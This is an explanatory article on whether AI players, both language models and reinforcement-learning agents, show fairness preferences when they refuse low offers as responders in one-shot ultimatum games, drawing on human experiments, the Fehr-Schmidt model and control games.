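# Costly rejection by AI responders in one-shot ultimatum games

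## The ultimatum game and the responder's decision

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the money is split as proposed; otherwise both players receive nothing. Economists have run the game with people for more than forty years, largely because many responders give up real money rather than accept a split they find unfair. More recently, researchers have begun to use computer programs as players, both language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and agents that learn by trial and error. If such a program refuses a low offer, the refusal might reflect something like a human concern for fairness, or it might have a more mundane cause.

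### The rules and the prediction

Suppose an experimenter gives a proposer $100 to divide with a stranger, the responder. The proposer offers $20. The responder, who knows the total, can accept or refuse the offer but cannot negotiate. If the responder accepts, the responder gets $20 and the proposer keeps $80; if the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, write the same rules in symbols. The proposer divides a sum *p* into two non-negative amounts, *x* for the proposer and *y* for the responder. The responder then chooses δ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. The proposer receives δ*x* and the responder receives δ*y*, so the responder can let the split stand or destroy all of *p*, but cannot move money from one player to the other.

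Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. The responder decides last. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive *y*, even $1, because rejecting pays nothing. (At an offer of exactly zero, the two options pay the same.) A proposer who also cares only about money, and expects the responder to reason this way, has no reason to offer more than the smallest positive amount. If the players deal in whole dollars, the proposer offers $1 and keeps $99.

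That is not the only stable outcome in theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither player would gain by changing plan alone, and the ultimatum game has many. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below $40 and the proposer offers exactly $40. The proposer cannot gain by offering less, since the responder would refuse, and the responder gets $40 without having to carry out the threat. Güth and Kocher point out that plans of this form can support any division of the sum. Game theorists usually discard all but the most lopsided of these equilibria because the threat is not credible. A responder who wanted only money would accept $20 if it were offered. The stricter standard, subgame perfection, requires each plan to be the best choice at every point in the game, even those the players never reach.

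Threatening to refuse $20 can be shrewd before the proposer has moved. Once the proposer has offered $20, carrying out the threat costs the responder $20 and, if the players never meet again, brings in nothing. Backward induction therefore rules out refusal at that stage if both players care only about money.

A game is one-shot if the players play it once, with no later round, reputation or reply that the choice could affect. Otherwise, refusing $20 today could be a sensible way to get $40 tomorrow. Costly rejection means refusing a positive offer and so giving up the amount offered. Refusing an offer of zero does not count, because the responder gives up nothing. A responder's acceptance threshold, which experimenters also call the minimum acceptable offer, is the smallest share of the sum that the responder accepts. Someone who accepts $30 out of $100 but refuses $29 has a threshold of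 30 percent. The responder in the theory, who cares only about money, has a threshold of the smallest unit available, such as one dollar or one cent.

A single threshold fully describes a responder only if they accept every offer above it. Most people behave this way, according to Güth and Kocher, but a few reject offers of more than half. Such rejections were common in parts of Papua New Guinea, according to CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, perhaps because a large gift leaves the recipient with a debt that is hard to repay.

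### What people do

Werner Güth had studied the game in theory before running it as an experiment. At a workshop in 1977 he obtained 1,000 German marks for experiments. He wanted to avoid the face-to-face contact of earlier bargaining studies, in which looks, talk and prior acquaintance could affect the result. The results appeared in Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Slides by the economist Armin Falk, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, list only 21 offers, over sums of 4 to 10 marks. The average offer was 37 percent, and seven of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4 (30 percent). When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

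A sample of 21 is small, but hundreds of experiments followed. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. They included only games played for real money, which matters when comparing the results with those of a program that receives none. The average offer was 40.4 percent of the sum, and the average refusal rate was 16.2 percent. Refusal rates varied much more across studies (0 to 40 percent) than average offers did (26 to 58 percent). *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), a later meta-analysis with 96 ultimatum results, also puts the usual offer at about 40 percent.

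The 16 percent figure is easy to misread. It is an average over the offers that proposers actually made, and most proposers made decent ones, so it reveals very little about how responders treat bad ones. For that one needs refusals broken down by the size of the offer. CORE Econ, a free economics textbook, gives such a breakdown for two groups, adapted from a 2006 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues:

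| Share offered to the responder | US students refusing | Kenyan farmers refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 35% | 90% |
| 30% | 15% | 48% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The usual summary of the human evidence is that proposers offer 40 to 50 percent and responders refuse about half of all offers below 20 percent. The range for offers holds up reasonably well. Güth and Kocher give the same one, although the average offer in the pooled data is at the bottom of it. The refusal rate is less well supported. *Learning to Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) put the chance of a low offer being refused at roughly half, but the American students in the table refused fewer than half of the 10 percent offers, and the farmers refused all of them. Güth and Kocher describe a higher refusal rate than the usual summary does, with acceptance falling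 quickly towards zero below 20 percent.

"About half" is therefore best taken as a rough midpoint between populations that differ a great deal. A program that refused 40 percent of the 10 percent offers would match the American students but refuse far less often than the Kenyan farmers. CORE Econ notes that people in rural Missouri were even more likely than the farmers to refuse low offers, so nationality does not explain the gap. Reports that an AI system plays "like a human" should therefore specify which population it was compared with.

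The table also shows why the responder's decision is more informative than the proposer's. Consider a proposer among the Kenyan farmers who wants only money. Offering 50 percent is safe and leaves the proposer with 50. Offering 40 percent leaves 60 and succeeds 96 times in 100, for an expected payoff of about 58 percent of the sum. Offering 30 percent would leave 70, but only about half of responders accept, so the expected payoff drops to 36. A greedy proposer who knows the neighbours therefore offers 40 percent, which was the farmers' most common offer. Among the students, the same calculation favours 30 percent, which was also their most common offer. Generous offers may come from fairness or from a good guess about what others will refuse, and the offers alone do not show which. The responder in a one-shot game moves last, so the decision does not depend on predicting anyone's reaction.

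The evidence suggests that people who refuse offers have not simply misunderstood the game. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly, each time against a different stranger. Beginners' errors should become rarer with practice, but as responders gained experience they became more likely to refuse low offers and more likely to accept high ones. People do refuse less often when the sums are larger, but economists have mostly concluded that many responders care about something besides their own money. They have built this into formal models such as the Fehr-Schmidt model, in which players dislike having less than the other player.

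### How a machine plays

To have a language model play, the experimenter writes a prompt that gives the rules, the sum and the offer, and asks for a decision. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "accept" a probability of 70 percent and "reject" 30 percent, and that this word alone determines the decision. With the same model and offer, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of rejection to about 16 percent, and raising it to 2 increases the chance to about 40 percent. Near zero, the model accepts almost every time. Because the answer can vary from one draw to the next, researchers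 put the same prompt to the model many times. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models as proposers, using instructions from an earlier experiment with people, and queried each model 150 times per condition at its default temperature. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1 in that study, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so their decision depends on a long series of draws.

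A 35 percent refusal rate among students means that some of them would refuse the offer and others would not, whereas the same rate for a language model means that a single system gave different answers to the same question across runs.

A reinforcement-learning agent needs no text at all. It has a set of actions, here accept and refuse, and after each action it receives a reward, which is just a number. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a common method, Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, now and then picks one at random in order to explore, and after each round shifts its estimate towards the reward it has just received. In a one-shot game there is no future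 reward to add in, so the update is simple:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × reward

Here η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast new experience replaces old. Suppose the offer is $20, the reward equals the money, both estimates start at zero and η is 0.1. The first acceptance moves the estimate for "accept" to 2, the second to 3.8 and the third to 5.42, and further acceptances move it closer to 20. The estimate for "refuse" stays at zero. With enough practice at each size of offer, an agent trained this way ends up preferring to accept every positive amount, much like the responder in the textbook argument. It still refuses occasionally while it explores. If it chooses at random in one round out of ten, it refuses about 5 percent of offers, but those refusals don't reflect a preference. For such an agent to refuse low offers consistently, its training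 would have to differ in some way, for example by using a reward that includes more than money or a set-up in which refusing leads to higher rewards later.

Anyone who tests an AI as the responder has two questions to answer. The first is whether it rejects positive offers when doing so forfeits its share and has no later consequences. The second is whether any such rejections show a preference about how the money is divided, or only reflect imitation of human answers, a reward its designers built in, or chance.

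## Why a one-shot refusal can show a preference for fairness

A fairness preference means caring about how fair a split is for its own sake, not for what fairness earns later. Experimenters cannot observe this preference directly, so they usually look for a choice that money cannot explain and then rule out other explanations. Refusals suit this approach better than offers do because they have fewer competing explanations.

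### The last mover's choice

A generous offer may come from fairness or from fear of refusal. Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. A proposer who shares only to avoid a refusal should give nothing in this game.

Polachek and colleagues ran the dictator and ultimatum games on ten language models, the newest of which date from late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator. In the ultimatum game its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more, and its written reasoning included estimates of how little it could offer without risking a refusal. Its larger offers therefore look strategic. Four other models, including GPT-5.1, also generally offered more when the other player could refuse. The remaining five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. Neither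 a wish to avoid refusal nor a steady concern for fairness can explain that, since a steady concern for fairness should not weaken when the other player can refuse. It is therefore hard to infer any motive from a generous offer by one of those five models.

The responder moves last, so does not have to guess how anyone will react. The payoffs of both options are certain, so attitude to risk does not matter either. If a responder understands that the game is one-shot and still refuses $20, neither beliefs about the proposer nor hope of a later gain can explain the choice, so something other than money must have outweighed the $20.

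This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternative explanations is. One alternative is chance. A language model that refuses one in ten offers of 20 percent might also refuse one in ten equal splits, in which case the refusals would not be evidence of a preference for fairness. Other alternatives are spite, anger at the proposer's intentions and concern for self-image, and separating these from a dislike of unequal splits requires further control games.

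Acceptance is weaker evidence than refusal, because someone who takes the $20 may dislike the split a lot, but not enough to give up $20 to undo it.

### From a threshold to an envy weight

To say how much dislike a refusal implies, one needs a model of the trade-off. The standard one comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. In their model, a player's utility in a two-player game is:

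utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other gets more) − β × (amount by which the player gets more)

The envy weight, α, measures how much a player minds each unit by which the other gets more. The second weight, β, does the same for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1.

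Set the total to 1 and let *s* be the responder's share. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*. If *s* is below one half, the proposer is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, and the responder's utility from accepting is:

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)

Refusing leaves both players with zero. There is no money and no inequality, so the utility is also zero. The responder refuses when accepting would be worse than that:

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) < 0

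*s*(1 + 2α) < α

*s* < α/(1 + 2α)

The last expression gives the acceptance threshold. For example, an offer of $20 out of $100 leaves the responder $60 behind the proposer. If α is 0.5, the envy term is $30, so accepting is worth 20 − 30 = −10 and the responder refuses. If α is 0.25, the envy term is $15, so accepting is worth 5 and the responder accepts.

An experimenter usually observes a threshold *t* and wants to infer the weight α from it. Rearranging the formula gives α = *t*/(1 − 2*t*), so a threshold of 30 percent implies α = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

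| Envy weight α | Acceptance threshold | Proposer's loss per $1 given up, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 10% | $9.00 |
| 0.33 | 20% | $4.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $3.00 |
| 0.75 | 30% | $2.33 |
| 1 | 33.3% | $2.00 |
| 4 | 44.4% | $1.25 |
| about 7 | 46.7% | $1.14 |

The last column is perhaps the most intuitive way to think about α. If the responder refuses an offer of $20, it gives up $20 and the proposer loses $80, which is $4 for each dollar the responder gives up. A responder with α = 1 will give up a dollar only if the proposer loses at least $2, so it refuses this offer. The same responder accepts an offer of $40, because refusing would make the proposer lose only $1.50 for each dollar the responder gave up.

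As the threshold approaches one half, α grows faster and without limit. Moving the threshold from 10 to 30 percent raises α by about 0.6, whereas moving it from 44.4 to 46.7 percent raises it by about 3. If a test uses offers in steps of 5 points and a program accepts 45 percent but refuses 40, its α could be anywhere from 2 to 4.5. Small measurement errors near the equal split can therefore greatly change the average α across programs, so it is safer to report the thresholds themselves.

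Fehr and Schmidt also suggested a rough distribution of α, in which 30 percent of people have an α of 0 and accept anything, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1, and 10 percent have 4. They chose these numbers to match results from ultimatum games, so the model has to be tested on other games. In one of them, a single proposer makes an offer to five competing responders. The distribution implies an 83 percent chance that at least one of the five does not care about being behind, in which case the model predicts that the proposer can offer nothing and still have the offer accepted. In the final round of the one experiment available at the time, 71 percent of responders set a threshold of exactly zero, which fits the prediction reasonably well.

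The linear formula does worse in the dictator game. It predicts that people give half or nothing, but in one study about 60 percent gave something in between. That failure concerns β more than α, but it is a reason not to treat either weight as a fixed quantity inside a person. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a stricter test, in which researchers estimate each person's weights in one game and use them to predict the same person's choices in another. This test suits language models well because an experimenter can start each game in a fresh conversation.

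The model's threshold is a share of the total, so a responder who refuses $10 out of $100 must also refuse $100,000 out of $1 million, although people refuse less often as the sums grow. The threshold is also a sharp cutoff, so the model can't describe a program that refuses an offer on some runs and accepts the same offer on others unless one adds a random element. Because β is less than 1, a responder in the model never refuses an offer of more than half, so no value of α describes a program that turns down 60 percent.

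Fehr and Schmidt deliberately left intentions out of their model, so in their formula an 80–20 split is equally bad whether a greedy proposer or a coin toss produced it. An earlier model by the economist Matthew Rabin includes intentions, but it applies only to a narrow class of two-player games, and Fehr and Schmidt also wanted to analyse markets and groups.

They also take the equal split as the standard of fairness, because people enter the laboratory as strangers of equal standing and get their roles by lot. An equal split is less obviously the natural standard when a person bargains with a program that has no use for money. An α computed for a language model is best read as a summary of its choices, and it is comparable with the human figures only if the payoffs mean something similar to the model and to people.

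### Could refusal be a habit?

People usually deal with each other more than once. A market trader who accepts one insulting price can expect more of them, so refusing benefits the trader in the long run. People who have learned this all their lives might keep refusing in a laboratory, where it no longer benefits them, even if they don't care about fairness itself.

Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, defend a version of this view based on social norms. They doubt that newcomers to a laboratory game are maximising anything, selfish or otherwise. In their account, the wording and setting of the experiment trigger a norm, and the players follow it. The norm developed because it helped people coordinate in the repeated games of ordinary life.

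Responders in ultimatum games mostly keep refusing low offers over the ten or so rounds they typically play, but this is poor evidence that they have a taste for refusing, because an unprofitable habit can last much longer than that. Binmore and Swierzbinski point to a computer simulation from the earlier work behind *Learning to Be Imperfect*. Simulated populations of proposers and responders divided $40, starting from a norm under which the responder got about $33. Strategies that earned more became more common. Behaviour took some 5,000 rounds to change significantly, and eventually settled at $30 for the proposer and $10 for the responder. Change was slow because, as long as nearly everyone makes high offers, a responder who would refuse low ones almost never has to, so the habit costs almost nothing.

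The simulation is less helpful for explaining actual refusals. In a Nash equilibrium of this game nobody refuses a positive offer, but real responders refuse many. To explain this under the norm theory, we have to assume that the two players sometimes follow different norms, or that some proposers gamble. That is plausible, but a responder who then refuses a $20 offer loses real money, so we also have to assume that the habit is strong enough to make them refuse anyway.

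Binmore and Swierzbinski also report an experiment on how easily such norms form. Subjects played a bargaining game with repeated offers, in which delay shrinks the gains. They played eight practice games against a computer that steered them towards either an equal outcome of 4 each or a lopsided one of 8 and 2, then 16 games against each other. The practice worked fully for the equal outcome and partly for the lopsided one, where subjects came to expect that the first player should get a little more than 7. Groups that had practised the lopsided outcome moved steadily towards the equal one when theory favoured it, but groups that had practised the equal outcome hardly moved when theory favoured the lopsided one. Binmore and Swierzbinski attribute this to a fraction of players who are slow to give up a fair norm. One could equally suspect that some of these players liked equal splits, and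 the experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

A second version of the objection is that we inherited the habit genetically. Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, argue that costly punishment of strangers is maladaptive and evolved because it once benefited the individuals who practised it. In the usual form of this argument, our ancestors lived in small groups where they met the same people repeatedly, so our instincts misfire when a stranger makes an anonymous offer. Hagen and Hammerstein, in *Game theory and human evolution*, are similarly critical of the rival explanation that groups with strong fairness norms outcompeted others. They conclude that the experiments show the limits of how economists and biologists usually model the mind.

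Fehr and Henrich (2003) give the fullest reply in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* They argue that if people could not tell one-shot games from repeated ones, they would behave much the same in both. Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this with ultimatum games in which responders met a new proposer in each of ten rounds. In one condition, proposers knew nothing about the responder's past. In the other, they saw all of it, so responders could benefit from a reputation for toughness. When they could build a reputation, 82 percent of responders raised the minimum offer they would accept, and they did so immediately. None lowered their minimum by a statistically significant amount.

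This shows that people understand what reputation is worth, but the refusals that remain in the anonymous condition could still come partly from habit, because a habit can set a starting level which people then adjust. Subjects may also never quite believe that a game is anonymous. Fehr and Henrich checked this by asking 120 people after a series of public-goods games, in which members of a group choose how much to pay into a common pot. Ninety-six percent said they had believed they would meet new partners each round and stay anonymous. This suggests that subjects consciously believe what they are told about anonymity, although the question came after a different game and the answers cannot rule out an unconscious reaction. Fehr and Henrich reasonably complain that nobody has stated the unconscious version precisely enough to test.

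Their best evidence against a blind reflex comes from an experiment in which several responders received the same offer. If at least one accepted, the deal went through, so a lone refuser gave up the chance of money without punishing the proposer. When the offer was 20 percent, single responders refused it 80 percent of the time, but the rate fell to 15 percent with five responders. Yet responders who believed that all the others would refuse did so as often as in the ordinary game. Their refusals seem to have depended on whether refusing would punish the proposer, which should not matter to a reflex triggered by a low number.

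Part of the disagreement also disappears once we distinguish a motive's origin from the motive people have now. People probably like sugar because calories were once scarce, and they still like it. If evolution or upbringing left people with a real dislike of unfair splits, Burnham and Johnson could be right about its history and a refusal would still express a preference. Binmore and Swierzbinski raise a more fundamental objection, since they deny that inexperienced players are weighing fairness against money at all. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, makes a related distinction between a narrow reading of punishment experiments, as measurements of psychological tendencies in the laboratory, and a wide one, as evidence of how societies sustain cooperation. Inferring a preference from a refusal requires only the narrow reading.

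### A habit learned from text

A language model can pick up the habit without any bargaining history. Its training text contains people haggling, quarrelling and walking away from bad deals, mostly in relationships that continued, as well as many descriptions of how people play the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues suspect that several models make generous offers for a similar reason, namely that people praise fairness online and the models fall back on what is socially desirable. This conjecture is about proposers, but it applies at least as well to responders. Stating in the prompt that the game is one-shot may not override a pattern the model learned from people in continuing relationships.

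Fehr and Henrich's tests can easily be applied to AI models. A researcher can tell the model that future proposers will see its decisions, or add competing responders, and check whether its refusals change in the right direction. If they don't change, a fixed pattern is the better explanation. A change would be weaker evidence of a preference than it would be in a person, because the published literature reports that people become tougher when their reputation is at stake, and a model could reproduce that adjustment along with the refusal. Unfamiliar games are more informative because the training text contains no human answer to copy. A model whose refusals respond sensibly to costs and consequences in many such games has something that works like a preference, even if it came from imitation.

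### Being the kind of responder that refuses

The second objection does not depend on repeated dealings. Suppose that proposers can tell in advance how a responder will behave. A selfish proposer offers $1 to a responder who accepts any offer, and $40 to one who refuses anything less. The tough responder earns $39 more and never has to refuse. But the threat to refuse is hard to make credible, since a responder who wanted only money would accept an offer of $20.

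The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can solve this problem. Someone prone to anger will give up $20 to punish an insult, and people who can foresee this treat that person better. Akdeniz and van Veelen develop this idea in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. They suggest asking why humans have not evolved to play the subgame perfect equilibrium in games like the ultimatum game, and call the behaviour that can evolve instead "rationally irrational".

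A tough responder can earn more than one who accepts everything even if only some proposers can tell which kind they face. Suppose a fraction *p* of proposers can tell, and the rest offer everyone $20. The tough responder earns 40*p* on average, because they refuse every $20 offer. The responder who accepts everything earns *p* + 20(1 − *p*). The tough responder earns more if *p* is above about 34 percent. In such a population, an observer would see many one-shot refusals that each lose the responder $20, although the policy of refusing earns more on average.

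Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, applies similar reasoning to programs that know each other's source code. In the example, two programs play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Full cooperation gives each program 12 points, and full defection gives each 8. One program proposes to defect once while the other always cooperates, which would give the proposer 14 points and the other program 9. A program that considers only this deal would accept, because 9 points is more than the 8 it would get from full defection. Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse, because otherwise any program able to read its code will offer this deal and nothing better.

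Refusing everything short of the fair outcome would be wasteful when two programs honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky therefore suggests accepting a worse deal only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. If that share is 12 points, a program following this rule would accept 10 points for itself and 11 for the other side, but refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other side. The second deal gives the program more points, but accepting it would reward the other side for claiming an inflated share.

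In the ultimatum game, the responder cannot reduce the proposer's share directly, but can lower it on average by refusing some of the time. A proposer who offers $20 keeps $80 if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses such offers more than 37.5 percent of the time, the proposer expects less than the $50 that an equal split would bring. For an offer of $40, the threshold is about 17 percent. The American students described earlier refused such offers only somewhat less often. Refusal rates that rise smoothly as offers get worse are therefore equally consistent with a deterrent policy and a noisy dislike of inequality.

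### When a proposer can predict a model

A program's response to an offer can be much easier to predict than a human stranger's. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies the extreme case, in which programs can read each other's code before they play. Nobody can yet work out a language model's bargaining policy from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. But a proposer who knows which model will respond can test every offer from $1 to $50 on a copy beforehand, then propose the lowest one it accepts.

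How well a proposer can predict the responder's behavior from a copy depends on its access to the model. If the weights are public and the proposer knows the prompt and the temperature, the copy behaves like the original apart from random variation. If the model runs only on a company's servers, hidden instructions and unannounced updates make the prediction less accurate. A proposer that is the same model as the responder already has a copy. Published test results also help, since any future proposer can use them to estimate the responder's threshold.

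A person who plays once has only one offer at stake, but the same model weights may answer millions of users. Even if each conversation is one-shot, many proposers can learn how the model responds. A model might then refuse $20 because proposers offer $20 to models that accept it. That reason is strategic, so the refusal would not be evidence of a preference for fairness.

An experimenter can remove most of this reason by hiding the responder's identity. Proposers make their offers without knowing which model or person will answer, and the experimenter must tell the responder this, because a responder that believes proposers can recognise it still has grounds to keep up a tough policy. No offer can then depend on that particular responder's threshold, so a responder that refuses out of calculation should start accepting low offers. One that keeps refusing may dislike the split, or it may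 be carrying over a policy it learned where others could predict its behaviour, which brings back the habit objection.

How well the precaution works also depends on who else is in the pool. If one responder in a hundred is the model under test, raising its threshold from zero to 40 percent raises the chance that a $20 offer is rejected by one percentage point, too little to affect what a proposer does. If ninety in a hundred are copies of that model, a proposer who knows this can predict the response almost as well as without the precaution.

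## Control games that test other reasons for refusing

A responder who refuses $20 out of $100 with nothing to gain later may have a reason other than objecting to the split itself. The responder may be angry that the proposer chose to be greedy, or may be spiteful and like seeing someone else lose $80. Some responders may not want to see themselves as people who put up with insults, and others may have misunderstood the rules. Experimenters separate these motives with control games, variants of the ultimatum game that each remove one possible motive. If responders stop refusing when a motive is removed, that motive probably caused the refusals.

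### Anger at the proposer's choice

The simplest way to remove a greedy intention is to let chance set the split. The proposer still stands to get $80 and the responder $20, and refusing still leaves both with nothing, but the responder has no reason to be angry at the proposer. A responder who only dislikes unequal splits should refuse as often as before. In a 1995 experiment of this kind by Sally Blount, responders were willing to accept less when a random device had set the split than when the proposer had.

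Other experimenters replace the proposer with a computer. Sanfey (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 responders as they played rounds with $10 to split. Each responder first met ten people and was told that they would play once with each, and that no partner would learn how they had responded to the others. They then received ten offers from these people and ten identical offers from a computer. Half the offers were equal splits, and the rest gave the responder $3, $2 or $1. The experimenters had actually fixed the human offers in advance so that every responder saw the same ones. Responders accepted every equal split. They refused offers of $2 and $1 significantly more often when the offer came from a person (p = 0.003 and p = 0.02).

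So it matters who makes the offer, but this doesn't establish that anger is the reason. Replacing the proposer with a computer removes both the greedy intention and the person a refusal would hurt, since a computer has no use for the money. The result therefore fits anger, spite and a dislike of having less than another person about equally well. A random draw between two people is a better test, because a refusal still makes somebody lose $80.

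Sanfey favours an emotional explanation. Unfair offers from people produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust. Responders with more activity there refused more of these offers (the correlation was 0.45 on the right side and 0.39 on the left). But the region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, and 19 people is a small sample for a correlation.

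Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept a human proposer and varied what else the proposer could have offered. An 80–20 offer looks greedy if the proposer could have offered 50–50, but it is the kinder option if the only alternative was to keep all 100. The payoffs from accepting and refusing are the same in both cases, so the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts the same response. Yet refusal rates for the 80–20 offer varied systematically with the alternative, and were highest when the proposer had passed over an equal split. Falk and colleagues conclude that a model based only on how the money ends up divided cannot fully capture this behaviour.

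*Fairness and Smiling Mediate the Effects of Openness on Perceived Fairness* reports a result in the same direction. Its participants refused about 25 percent of offers when they perceived the proposer's intention as good and about 50 percent when they perceived it as bad. They also refused about 25 percent of the fair offers, which is unusually high, so the difference between the good-intention and bad-intention rates is more useful than the rates themselves.

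### When refusing does not hurt the proposer

In the impunity game, the responder can refuse the offer, but the proposer keeps their own share either way. If the split is 80–20, refusing reduces the responder's payoff from 20 to 0 and leaves the proposer with 80. Refusing therefore doesn't punish the proposer, and it widens the gap between the players from 60 to 80.

A Fehr-Schmidt responder never refuses in this game. If *s* is the responder's share of a total of 1, and *s* is no more than one half, the utilities are:

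accept: *s* − α(1 − 2*s*)

refuse: 0 − α(1 − *s*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives *s*(1 + α), which is positive for any positive offer. A higher envy weight therefore makes acceptance more attractive, whereas in the ultimatum game it makes refusal more attractive. Spite gives no reason to refuse either, because the proposer loses nothing. Someone who still refuses must be acting on an emotion, sending the proposer a message, protecting a self-image, or making a mistake.

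The human results conflict. When Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick ran the game in 1995, responders hardly ever refused. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues later found that 30 to 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers, even though refusing made the outcome more unequal. They also ran a private version in which the proposer never learns what the responder chose, so a refusal cannot even communicate anger. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) reports that responders refused at a similar rate in this version. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger or moral disgust makes people disregard immediate consequences and so commits them to behaving consistently, which preserves their integrity and, over time, their reputation.

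*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) investigates why the results differ. In Bolton and Zwick's experiment, proposers knew that refusals couldn't hurt them, so they often made unfair offers, and responders may have come to expect these and stopped minding. Yamagishi and colleagues controlled the offers more tightly. In one experiment, responders saw only unfair offers, but responders in such a set-up may doubt that a real person is on the other side. Yamagishi attributed the difference to wording, since Bolton and Zwick had not used the words "accept" and "reject".

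Buskens and colleagues therefore used those words and let real proposers choose between 50–50 and 80–20 without knowing which game they were in. Only the responders knew whether a refusal would reduce the proposer's payoff. The experiment had ten sessions of 14 to 18 people, half of them responders. Each person played 48 games against randomly changing partners, in alternating blocks of 12. Proposers learned only their total points, and only at the end. This made the impunity game effectively private, because a refusal did not change the proposer's total.

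Responders refused 33.3 percent of the 80–20 offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Refusals remained rare in the impunity game even with the words "accept" and "reject", so the wording explanation looks doubtful. The gap may be partly due to the design, though. Each responder played both games, and switching between them makes it obvious that refusal punishes the proposer in only one. Someone who plays the impunity game once, without the comparison, may react more like Yamagishi's responders.

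The responders reported being angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, perhaps because they could do nothing about them, yet they refused far less often. Even in the impunity game, the average anger rating was only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Frowning, which Buskens and colleagues measured with electrodes on the face, did not predict refusals. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* contains a similar pattern. Participants split ¥50, and they refused offers of ¥15, ¥10 and ¥5 less often in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, even though they gave lower fairness ratings there. Anger alone is therefore usually not enough to make people give up money, though it may still matter when refusing also punishes the person who caused it.

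The best evidence for self-image as a motive is that some people still refuse in private. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* compared private games, in which concern for reputation could not explain a refusal, with public ones. Refusal rates were significantly above zero in private and significantly higher in public. This fits a mixture of motives, in which concern for reputation adds to a feeling people have even when nobody is watching. It is hard to say whether that feeling is about self-image or is simply anger, because either could lead to the same private refusal.

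### Ruling out confusion

Confusion, one of the four motives, can produce refusals in any version of the game. Someone who doesn't realise that refusing forfeits the $20 will sometimes refuse, whatever happens to the proposer. The most direct control is a choice with no proposer, such as taking $20 or nothing. A responder who turns down the money here either hasn't understood the task or answers partly at random, and the experimenter should find out which before interpreting that responder's other refusals. Equal splits serve a similar purpose, and Sanfey's responders accepted all of them.

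The impunity game also tests for confusion. As in the ultimatum game, the responder gets either the offer or nothing, so a person who misunderstood those payoffs should refuse about equally often in both games. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, this kind of confusion can therefore account for at most 6.5 points of the 33.3 percent refusal rate. The other 26.8 points must depend on what happens to the proposer.

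In another experiment, refusing punished the proposer in one condition and rewarded the proposer in the other. Responders had the same information about their own payoffs in both, so anyone who learns only from their own earnings should behave identically. But responders refused significantly more when they knew that refusing punished the proposer.

### Retaliation without a cost

Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game costs the responder money, so a spiteful responder who is also greedy may accept $20 just as a forgiving one would. In 2016, Hilbig and colleagues introduced the uncostly retaliation game to separate greed from the wish to retaliate. In this game, the responder keeps the offered amount whatever happens and only decides how much of the proposer's share to destroy.

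Hilbig and Thielmann later used the game in two of ten studies of personality and economic choices. In the first of the two, participants imagined that a proposer had kept €30 of €40 and given them €10. They could leave the proposer's €30 alone or reduce it by €10, €20 or €30, and the money they removed went to nobody. Seventy-one percent left it alone, 16 percent removed €20, and 13 percent removed either €10 or €30.

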